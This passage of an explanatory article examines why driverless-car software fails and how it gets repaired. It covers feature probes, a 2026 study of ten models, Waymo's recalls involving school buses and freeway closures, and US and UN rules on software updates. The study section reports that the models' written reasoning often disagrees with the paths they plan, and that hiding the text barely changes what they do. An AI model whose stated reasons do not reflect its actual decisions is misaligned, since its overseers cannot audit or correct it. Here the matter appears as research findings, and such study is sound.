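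*probability that police are holding traffic = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·z + c)))*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each feature, and *c* is a constant. The driving model itself does not change.

This could help show what went wrong on Interstate 280. If the probe does no better than chance on new recordings, the model probably had no usable representation of a police block, and engineers should look at its training data. If the probe is right 95% of the time and the car still heads for the gap, the information was in the model but had too little influence on the car's path.

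A successful probe shows that the features contain the information, not that the planner uses it. Engineers can test whether it does by pushing the features in the direction *w*, as if the model had assigned a higher probability to a police block, and checking whether the car now stays back. The probe may also be detecting something other than the police block, such as flashing lights, if every police recording contained them.

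Rare events are harder to probe for. With 1,000 features and 100 recordings, a probe of this kind can perfectly separate almost any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss, so engineers need more recordings to test it. If they had hundreds of recordings of traffic breaks, they could have trained the car on them instead. They also have to think of a concept before they can probe for it.

### Models that explain themselves in words

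A model can write down its reasons before it acts, and anyone can read them. They help an engineer avoid the difficulties above only if they are faithful, meaning they describe the process that actually produced the action. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, as when a person makes up a respectable reason afterwards.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the actions a model states at least match the ones that follow. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The researchers chose scenes with road closures, accidents, construction, darkness, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, and added some ordinary intersections. Each scene has six camera views and an instruction such as "overtake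 truck driving on the right", which is sometimes deliberately impossible to follow.

They tested ten models on 400 of the scenes. Four were built for driving, three for robots in general, and three were general-purpose language models that also accept images. Each model was given the first four seconds of a scene and had to write its reasoning and plan a path for the next five. A program scored the path from 0 to 10 according to which reference path it most resembled: 10 for the expert driver's, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignored the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. A path that matched none of them started at 3.5, and the program deducted up to two points for rough or winding driving.

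A second program extracted a steering action and an acceleration action for each of two time segments from the written reasoning, and compared them with the planned path. The researchers also simulated the stated actions with a simple physical model of a car to see whether they were better than the planned path.

| Model | Score of planned path | All stated actions match the path | Stated action better, when they differ* | Score if the car does what the text states |
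|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 76% | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 68% | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 80% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 61% | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 68% | 4.31 |
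| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 85% | 3.89 |

*Leaving out ties.

Each model departed from its stated reasoning in some way in at least half of the scenes. In the paper's example, the stated reasoning is that the right side of the lane is closed ahead, so the car will slow down and steer slightly left, but the planned path goes straight at the same speed. Asking the general-purpose models to reason in Spanish or Chinese gave similar results, with 21% to 42% of scenes fully consistent.

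The test is strict because a model fails a scene if any one of the four actions doesn't match. OneVL matched 77% of individual actions but all four in only 39% of scenes. The lowest and highest figures, 3% and 50%, are also hard to interpret. Both come from models that often copied the car's past path into their answer. When that happened, the researchers used a straight path at constant speed instead. The other eight models range from 14% to 44%.

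Wagner and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is usually right, but that most of the models fail to turn it into a path. The two Alpamayo models are the exception. They plan best but are among the least consistent, and they do worse when the car follows their text.

The researchers then hid the written reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path, and its score changed from 5.06 to 5.10. Doing the same to the other three driving models changed their scores by no more than about 0.2. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models' text random enough to be nonsense, the paths remained largely sensible. The paper also reports that reasoning models cope better with rare scenes than three driving models without written reasoning, which scored 2.74 to 3.52, although AutoVLA did not. But if Alpamayo 2 plans just as well with its text hidden, its advantage can't come from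 reading that text while driving. Training on explanations may still have helped.

An explanation can match the path a model chose without reflecting how the model chose it. OneVL, for example, computes its path from internal numbers, and a separate part of the model turns those numbers into text. The text has no influence on the path, yet OneVL was among the more consistent models at matching the two.

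The paper calls written reasoning more trustworthy to audit than people commonly assume, because it often describes a better action than the one the car takes. That is useful if engineers make the car follow the text, but much less useful for finding out why the car did something else. When a model writes that the lane is closed but the car drives on, the part that wrote the text had the information, but the part that steered may not have used it or even had it in usable form.

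These were short recorded scenes in which other traffic could not react, and their scores correlate only moderately (0.59) with those from full simulation. A real car would also plan again a moment later, which might bring its path back into line with the text.

### Checking the reasons against rules

Engineers can train a model to be more consistent. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with a fast process for simple scenes and a slower one for complicated scenes. A small network selects the process based on the camera image. In the slower process, the model describes conditions, important objects, available lanes and intentions in a fixed format before choosing an action such as "decelerate" or "change left".

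A program checks the form against fixed rules. If the form lists an obstacle in the car's path, the action must be to slow down or stop. If the form marks something as uncertain, the car may not accelerate. If the form lists no reason to stop, stopping counts as an error. During training the model earned points for obeying these rules, and the share of complicated scenes in which it broke no rules rose from 62.15% to 97.20% on the main test set.

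On six sets of harder scenes from other sources, with about 100 scenes in each, the share of answers that did not contradict themselves fell to an average of 85.18%. About one answer in seven contradicted itself, compared with one in 36 before. Scenes that depended on reading traffic signs were the worst, at 78.84%, while construction zones reached 89.12%. The planner also got worse at choosing a route, sending 25.10% of complicated scenes down the quick route, compared with 6.65% on the main test set. The quick route produces an action with no written reasons, so an engineer would find no explanation for many of the scenes where one was most needed.

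The rules check whether the parts of an answer are consistent, not whether they are true. A model that overlooks a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and drives on passes every rule. In a traffic break, if the form said "no obstacle, lane free", then "keep speed" would also pass, while stopping would fail as unexplained braking. Planning accuracy, which is measured separately, fell from 80.14% to 65.47%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of scene factors may miss uncommon situations. They have also tested only single decisions, not a car in moving traffic.

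### What recall filings disclose about causes

Regulators have less information than engineers about how the software decided. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field of the standard federal recall form blank in its filings on school buses (25E084), flooded roads (26E026) and freeway construction zones (26E035). Leaving out the cause seems to be a habit, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, on collisions with poles, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on gates and chains, have only "NR" in that field.

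Companies sometimes explain the software's decision in their filings. In the school-bus filing, Waymo told NHTSA that it had changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After the change, the software could wrongly predict that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would then drive off to clear the road. This is a good explanation because it identifies both the change that introduced the fault and the priority, clearing the road, that turned a wrong prediction into a wrong manoeuvre.

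The construction-zone filing is vaguer. Waymo told NHTSA that in six events in Phoenix its cars had not recognised signs closing a ramp. For seven cars that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, it gave two possible explanations joined by "and/or". Waymo had taken its cars off freeways until it could identify and address the root causes, and it began to bring them back on 25 June. When it submitted the filing a week later, it didn't specify which explanation applied. Perhaps the seven cars failed for different reasons, or perhaps Waymo knew more than it wrote. In the flood filing, Waymo describes what the car did but doesn't explain what caused it.

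The federal regulation behind the form, 49 CFR 573.6, requires a description of the defect, the safety risk, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. It doesn't clearly require a root cause. When NHTSA demanded an amended filing on the flood recall, it named the remedy as the missing item.

A separate NHTSA order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes. The current version has applied since 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026), a company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist also counts. Operators of driverless cars must also report crashes that need a tow truck, and lesser ones if the damage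 probably exceeds $1,000. The current version dropped the towing rule for Level 2 cars, a change Consumer Reports objects to in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

The order gets reports to NHTSA quickly when there is a crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that one such report led the agency to open an investigation on 28 January 2026, after a Waymo struck a child near a school. But the order does not cover a car that passes a school bus, enters a closed lane or tries to drive around the police if it hits nothing. A media report prompted NHTSA's first investigation of Waymo and school buses.

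Once an investigation is open, the agency can ask for much more, including causes. In November 2026 it began examining whether the school-bus repair had worked, since most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. One aim, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". The agency needs the causes to judge the repair, because the repair failed if the old conflict over blocking the bus has returned, but may have worked if a remote helper gave a wrong answer, as in Austin. In that case, the fleet needs a different repair.

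Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but Waymo is cited only when a camera or an officer catches the car. A count of all its cars' encounters with stopped buses would be stronger evidence, and only Waymo has the data to produce it.

Federal rules may eventually require more. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on safety and transparency. A month later, the agency announced a three-year project to support the first national performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Such standards would test how the cars behave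 rather than how their software makes decisions.

### Whether opacity causes the failures

Not every failure can be blamed on software that nobody can understand. After the fatal Tempe crash, investigators could follow Uber's software label by label. In San Antonio, the software detected the flood and slowed the car, so the fault was in the response, not in detecting the flood. Making either system easier to understand would not by itself have changed what the car did.

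Testing can miss a fault when engineers cannot see why the software made a decision. Suppose a car stays behind the patrol cars in 300 staged traffic breaks, but only because their lights are flashing. It passes every test but fails the first time an officer leaves the lights off. If engineers could see why the car stayed back, one run would be enough to warn them. Otherwise, they have to think of running a test with the lights off.

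Opacity probably slows repairs as well, though we can't tell by how much from the public record. Waymo's engineers had traced the school-bus fault by the end of October 2025, within about six weeks of the first known event, so engineers can sometimes find the cause of a fault even in a complicated system. Some of the delay in any repair comes from noticing the problem and testing the new version. Measuring the effect of opacity would require comparing two fleets of similar ability, one with software that is easier to interpret, and nobody has published such a comparison.

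Making a model readable can also make it drive worse. When Wagner and colleagues restricted the car to actions that the Alpamayo models could put into words, the scores fell by nearly 0.4. Part of this loss comes from the small vocabulary of actions, since a dozen verbs may be too few to capture a driver's skill. Even the expert driver's own actions scored only 5.93 after the same translation.

### Human drivers are opaque too

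Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators required AI systems to explain their decisions. He said people can't explain how they do most things either, and that regulators should judge the systems by how they perform. Driving examiners already judge learners this way. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for Hinton's point about people. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it.

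One reply is that a short driving test works for people because the examiner can assume they already know a lot. A learner who parks well and stops at red lights also knows what a police officer is, even though the test doesn't cover it, but a network that passes the same test might not recognize one. The cars in a fleet also share the same errors, and a new software release can change those errors overnight.

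People's explanations help others predict what they will do, even though the explanations are unreliable. Hogan's account of his first traffic break is probably tidier than what he thought at the time, but anyone who hears it can guess that he would stay behind a police motorcycle too. The Alpamayo models' text doesn't support that kind of guess, because the models' paths barely depend on the text.

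Hinton's side can answer some of this well, because engineers can test software far more thoroughly than an examiner can test a person. They can run the same version through the same scene a thousand times, changing details such as whether the lights are on or the officer is on a motorcycle, and learn what it responds to without reading its internal numbers. Performance is the right standard for ordinary streets, where there is a long crash record to judge. For a repair to a rare fault, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own experiments, which the recall form has no field for.

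## How engineers repair a fault, and why repairs fail

Waymo's engineers took 56 days to correct the school-bus fault, from the first known event on 22 September 2025 to 17 November, when the last affected car received new software. A year later, NHTSA was investigating whether the correction had worked. Waymo's cars have also kept entering closed freeway lanes, despite two rounds of repairs.

### The steps of a repair

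Companies organise the work differently, but a repair usually involves these steps:

1. Someone notices that a car did something wrong.
2. Engineers reproduce the mistake, usually by running the car's recorded sensor data through the same software again.
3. They work out the cause.
4. They decide what to change. The options include the hand-written code, the training data, the map and the places where the fleet may drive.
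5. If the fault lies in a trained network, they retrain it.
6. They check the new version for regressions.
7. They release the new version to a few cars, and then to more.
8. If the company decides that the fault is a safety defect, it files a recall with NHTSA. It may do this before a repair exists, as Waymo did with floods.

The first step, finding the fault, is harder than it sounds. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the company found the first known school-bus event by monitoring its cars in service. The car had slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then continued before the stop arm was retracted, and it received no ticket. Austin's school district reviewed footage from its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district has videos going back to the first week of classes in August 2025.

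NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo in Atlanta that stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. This also happened on 22 September and may be the event in Waymo's filing, although the car in the filing apparently only slowed.

Engineers can't tell from a single event whether anything has changed. Suppose a fleet averages one such event a week and a new release raises this to three. Even without the new release, about 8% of weeks would have three or more events by chance. Six or more events over two weeks would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so a careful team might wait for the second week before blaming the release. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October, while analysing an increase in how often the cars passed buses with the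 stop arm out.

To reproduce the fault, engineers can run the recording through the August software and check that the car moves off again. They can then try the previous release. If the car now stays put, a change between the two releases caused the fault. If there were 64 changes, the engineers build a version with only the first 32 and run the recording again. If the car moves off, the change that caused the fault is among those 32, and if it stays put, the change is among the later 32. They halve the list each time and find the change in six tests. In practice, some changes don't work without others, and a retrained network counts as one change no matter how many of its weights differ.

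### Two sensible features that clashed

Such a search would probably have led to the new method for predicting what other road users intend, but the fault also depended on an older feature for making way for priority vehicles. Each was reasonable by itself, but the new method triggered the older feature when it wrongly predicted that a waiting car was in a bus's way.

Clashes like this are hard to rule out in advance because features can combine in so many ways. Software with 200 features has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Most features never affect each other, and engineers can dismiss many pairs by thinking about them. But to catch this clash, someone would have had to ask what a feature for making way for buses does when the car has stopped for a bus.

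The engineers could have gone back to the previous release, which is often the fastest repair, but this would have removed every improvement in the August release and brought back any faults it had corrected. They could also have corrected the prediction method. In the filing, Waymo describes a third repair, which was to change the priority. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

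With the priority changed, the car should stay put even if the prediction is wrong again. But the repair, as Waymo describes it, applies only to school buses. If the software wrongly predicted that a waiting car was blocking a fire engine, for example, the car might still move off at the wrong moment.

### When a programmer has to revisit the code

Some of a driverless car's faults lie in code that a person wrote, and a programmer has to revise that code to fix them. Two examples are Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking and the instruction to discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed. A programmer can write such a correction in minutes, although testing it takes much longer.

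A trained network has no line of code that describes a school bus, so engineers have to change the training examples and train it again. A hand-written rule can also depend on a network. Suppose a rule keeps the car stopped while the network's estimated probability of an active stop signal is above 90%. The lights on the bus flash, and when they are dark the estimate falls to 85%, so the car drives off. The programmer would find no mistake in the rule, because the fault comes from the network's estimate. The programmer could still add a delay, so that the car waits several seconds after it last detects a signal, or the engineers could train the network on more examples of flashing lights.

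Other repairs involve little or no programming, such as the weather limits and map updates that NHTSA lists as the interim remedy for the flood recall.

| Where the trouble lies | Repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-written rule or weight | Change the code | The new rule may be wrong somewhere else |
| A trained network | Add examples and retrain | Other learned behaviour may change as well |
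| The map | Update the map | It covers only the changes that someone has reported |
| Not yet known, or no repair is ready | Restrict where or when the fleet drives | The car is no better at handling the situation |

Retraining can make a network overestimate how often rare events happen, a side effect that is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 of the ten million short recordings in a training set show a school bus with its stop arm out. To give these examples more influence, engineers use each one about a thousand times as often as the others, so that they make up roughly 1% of the training. The network gets a strong signal about stop arms, but it also learns that they are common.

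The effect follows from the usual formula for combining evidence:

*odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the evidence*

Suppose a blurred red shape is 100 times as likely to appear when a stop arm is out as when none is. In real traffic, where the odds of an extended stop arm are about 1 to 100,000, seeing the shape raises them to 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%. In the altered training set, where the odds start at 1 to 99, the network learns to give the same shape a probability of about 50%. The car might then stop for a red sign on a parked van. Engineers can adjust the network's output to correct for this, or collect more real examples instead of repeating the old ones. They also need plenty of examples of buses without active signals, or the network may learn to stop for anything large and yellow.

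### Releasing the new version

Before release, engineers compare the old and new versions on a large set of scenes. Fewer total mistakes are not enough to justify releasing the new version. If it corrects 40 mistakes in 10,000 scenes and makes 10 new ones, it makes 30 fewer overall, but releasing it would be unwise if one of the new mistakes is failing to stop for a child whom the old version stopped for.

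Engineers then release the new version to part of the fleet. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so 5% of the fleet would cover about 100,000 miles in a week. A fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles has a 63% chance of appearing in that week, while one that occurs once per 10 million miles has a 1% chance. A staged release can therefore catch a common fault before it reaches the whole fleet, but will usually miss a rare one.

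It did not catch the school-bus fault. The faulty release came out in August, when schools in Austin had just reopened, so the first cars to get it may not have encountered many school buses.

Staging also leaves the old fault in the cars still waiting for the update. The school-bus repair took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, from 5 to 17 November. If Waymo updated the cars at a steady pace, the average car waited six days. Waymo knew of 12 citations over about seven weeks, or one every four days, so the six-day delay might account for one or two more. The delay seems justified, because staging gives Waymo a chance to catch a serious new fault before all 3,067 cars have it.

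| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known event | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a repair outside its normal schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
| 17 November | The last cars receive it | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
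| 10 December | Waymo submits the filing | 79 |

About two-thirds of the 56 days passed before Waymo decided to release the repair. Waymo then took six days to complete the final validation and make the first installation. Noticing the pattern sooner would therefore have saved more time than faster over-the-air updates.

### School buses after the repair

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after it understood the repair had been made. These violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the district's count starts on 5 November, when most cars were presumably still waiting for the update.

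Later violations are harder to dismiss because every affected car had the new software by then. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations in total, including four between 11 December and 12 January. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a video from the early hours of 19 December in which an adult and a child cross the street near a school bus. A Waymo slows but doesn't appear to stop completely. The car in the first event in Waymo's filing also slowed and went on, so the video doesn't show whether the old fault had returned or this car had a different one.

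Waymo and the district also tried to collect better data. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, two Waymo cars spent four hours with seven of the district's buses, but Waymo vehicles committed further violations afterwards. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the cars were there to record "various light patterns and conditions".

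This purpose suggests that the engineers thought the cars sometimes misread the buses' signals. The violation on 12 January also began when the software was uncertain about a bus's signals, and a remote helper wrongly told the car that none were active. The recall, however, describes a different fault, in which the car had stopped or was stopping for the bus and then wrongly decided to move out of the bus's way. Recordings of the lights were the right data to collect if the cars were misreading them, though seven buses in four hours is a small sample. They would be of little use for fixing a fault in the planner.

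The dates of the earlier violations also suggest more than one cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused a violation in May, and it had reached only some of the fleet by the first week of classes in Austin. Waymo's engineers may have repaired the fault they described to NHTSA and left others in place.

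NHTSA's investigation of the repair, which it calls a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times. The agency found that most of the incidents came after the repair, while Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Both can be true if most of the incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026.

Waymo's lack of citations could be strong evidence that its cars rarely pass school buses illegally, depending on how many violations lead to a citation. Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Blad, says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters each week. Assuming 2,000 a week, the fleet would have 40,000 encounters over 20 school weeks. If none involved a violation, we could be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about one in 13,000 encounters. But if only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the lack of citations shows only that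 the rate is below about one in 1,300, with the same confidence. The fleet could then still pass a bus illegally once or twice a week.

### Three rounds of repairs on the freeway

The ramp-closure events in Phoenix began with one car on 11 April 2026, and five more followed on 19 April. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the company's Field Safety Committee began to review them the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learn of freeway closures and respond to them. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a good list of closures could help.

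Seven Waymo cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and the company took its fleet off the freeways again the next day. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. In a version of its recall filing dated 17 June, Waymo told NHTSA only that the software would get better at avoiding construction zones and at detecting when the car was in one.

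According to its amended filing of 2 July, Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and finished on 29 June, 79 days after the first event. News reports differ on when freeway service resumed, but the filing gives a start date of 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

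| Events | What Waymo's cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| April, Phoenix | Six drove past ramp-closure signs | Restricted freeway driving, then improved awareness of closures |
| May, Bay Area | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes | Left the freeways, then updated the software |
| October and November | Eleven further events in closed lanes | Left the freeways, with a repair still in development |

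Rivers reports a third set of events from Waymo's new recall documents: eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the events in May. Accounts disagree on whether three cars entered the closed part of Route 101 before or after the traffic break on Interstate 280. Nobody reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events.

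The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" when it banned them from freeways on 11 November. According to Hogan, Waymo halted freeway operations nationwide a week later. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall covered only the fifth generation. The Straits Times reports that Waymo is still working on the remedy. Until it is ready, Waymo can avoid the fault only by keeping its cars off freeways.

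The June update may have reduced the rate of these events, even though the number listed fell only from 13 in the spring to 11 in the autumn. The fleet had grown by then, and freeway service had spread to Miami in May and Austin in September. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. Waymo has not published the figures needed to compare the rates, and its June filing refers to "other events" that it does not list. Even half the old rate may be far too high to keep road workers safe.

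The June update also improved the software's response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". No report mentions a construction zone on the stretch of Interstate 280 where the traffic break took place. If the improvement applied only where the software detected one, the repair could have worked as its engineers intended and still made no difference there.

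The DMV's test for lifting the ban is broader, covering "other roadway situations" as well as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo told CBS News it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Those drives should give its engineers recordings of closed lanes without relying on the software to stay out of them.

### Repairs that fit only the cases seen

Engineers usually begin with the events they have, and this limits what a repair can cover. Suppose a fault has one common form that causes 60% of the events and 40 rare forms that cause 1% each. The engineers study 12 events and completely repair every form they find. The chance that a particular rare form was not among the 12 is 0.99¹², or 89%. The rate that remains is therefore:

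*40 × 1% × 0.89 = 35% of the original rate*

The number of events falls by almost two-thirds, and the company can honestly report a large improvement. But a school district with cameras on its buses still records violations and reasonably concludes that the repair has failed. Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement" in Austin and the district's complaint could both be right for this reason. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody outside Waymo can check how many forms the real fault has.

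Engineers can aim for a broader repair. For example, a rule against entering any closed lane covers more closures than a rule against driving between cones, provided that the software can tell when a lane is closed. Another fairly broad repair is to make the car slow down whenever the software detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down does little harm if there is no construction zone, and gives the car more time to respond if there is one. But the car will not slow down if the software fails to detect that it may be in a construction zone.

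Retraining is difficult because engineers choose the examples but can't directly choose what the network learns from them. They might add recordings of seven parked buses with flashing lights to teach the network to keep the car stopped for any bus with active signals. The network could instead learn something about buses in that setting and still score well on tests made from the same day's recordings. To detect this, the engineers need test recordings from other streets and of other districts' buses.

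A model trained to imitate human drivers can also learn their mistakes. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, and a model will learn from recordings of drivers like these unless engineers find and remove them or penalise the behaviour in training. A network may also learn to recognise the signals perfectly while the part that chooses the path still gives them too little weight.

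Koopman suspects that end-to-end training has made Waymo's repairs harder. This speculation is plausible because engineers cannot simply edit one behaviour in a large network, but Waymo has not disclosed which parts of the school-bus repair were retraining and which were changes to code. Waymo also describes its design as only partly end-to-end. The clash between a prediction and a priority that Waymo described to NHTSA could also happen in a traditional modular system.

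### One repair for every car, and one fault

The best argument for the fleet is that a repair reaches every car. Once engineers correct a fault that appeared in Austin, cars in Atlanta benefit, and so do cars the company has not yet built. When a human driver gets a ticket in Austin, drivers in Atlanta learn nothing from it, and each year's new drivers have to start from the beginning. Updating 3,067 vehicles in twelve days is slow compared with a phone update, but no campaign to educate human drivers could reach all of them that fast.

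The Austin school district compares Waymo unfavorably with human drivers. About 98% of the drivers it cites for passing a school bus are not cited again, FOX 7 Austin reports, while Waymo's cars have collected two dozen citations. The 98% figure is weaker evidence that drivers learn from tickets than it seems. If a driver illegally passes one stopped bus in 1,000 and meets 20 more during the year, the chance of no further violation is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, even if the ticket taught the driver nothing. Drivers who get tickets probably passed stopped buses more often than that before being cited, so some of them presumably do learn.

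The fleet's two dozen violations come from many cars that meet buses every school day. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its encounters with buses, then check whether the fleet's rate falls after a repair. The district can reasonably reply that engineers should not need two dozen violations to correct a program that all the cars share.

Faults spread through a fleet the same way repairs do. The August release put the school-bus fault into cars in several cities within a few weeks. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that, according to NHTSA's notice, all of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

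This is why a scope restriction is valuable as a first response. It also reaches every car, and engineers can apply it before they understand the cause. Waymo could take its fleet off the freeways the day after the May events but needed six weeks to finish the software update. For the school-bus fault, Waymo could have kept its cars away from school routes at pick-up and drop-off times, as districts in Austin and Atlanta asked. It would have lost some morning and afternoon business, and the cars would have been no better at handling school buses, but the restriction would have prevented most of the violations while the engineers worked.

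### What the law asks of a software repair

A recall of a driverless fleet can document a repair that is already finished. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an example from 2025. Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had updated the software on all 1,212 affected vehicles by late December 2024, months before the recall.

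Waymo filed anyway because section 30118 of Title 49 of the US Code requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety, even if it has already repaired every vehicle. Federal rules allow five working days from that decision to file the report. In the construction-zone case, Waymo's Safety Board made the decision on 8 June, and NHTSA dates the company's report 12 June.

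In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo calls its two November recalls "voluntary" and a standard part of its approach to safety. They are voluntary in that NHTSA did not order them, but a company must file once it decides that it has a safety defect. The agency can also press a company to decide. Before the school-bus recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall.

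After a recall, NHTSA requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, which track how many vehicles have been repaired. These reports are useful for a faulty airbag, because many owners take years to bring in their cars. But a company that owns its whole fleet can update every car before the first report is due. The agency can't tell from the number of updated cars whether they now stop for school buses, so it has to open a recall query to find out.

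American law allows a company to release new driving software without prior federal approval. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA steps in if it finds a defect. In the European Union, Japan and other places that apply United Nations Regulation 156 on software updates, carmakers need approval for a type of vehicle before they can sell it, and the regulation extends this system to later changes in the vehicle's software.

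Under Regulation 156, which came into force in January 2021, the carmaker must have a certified process for managing updates. It must record which software each vehicle has, assess whether an update affects any system the authorities have approved, and keep the evidence. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must go back to the approval authority before releasing it. The vehicle must also stay safe if an update fails halfway, for example by returning to the previous version.

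| | United States | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an update | No federal approval | The maker assesses the effect, and needs approval if it changes an approved system |
| What triggers official action | A safety defect | A change that affects the approval |
| Records | A public filing for each recall | An audited record of updates and software versions |
| Main risk | A bad update reaches the road before anyone outside has checked it | A good repair may have to wait |

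The American system suits urgent repairs. Waymo could install its school-bus update six days after deciding to release it, and a requirement for prior approval might have left the fault in every car for weeks longer. The American system also produces public accounts of what went wrong, which Regulation 156 by itself does not require. But nobody outside the company has to examine a release such as the one in August before it is installed in cars on the road.

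Prior approval might not have stopped that release either. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer is the first to assess what an update affects, and Waymo's engineers evidently did not expect a new way of predicting what other road users will do to change how their cars wait for a school bus. To catch the problem, an outside examiner with the same description of the update would have had to think of testing it with a stopped school bus, at a moment when the car could appear to be in the way.
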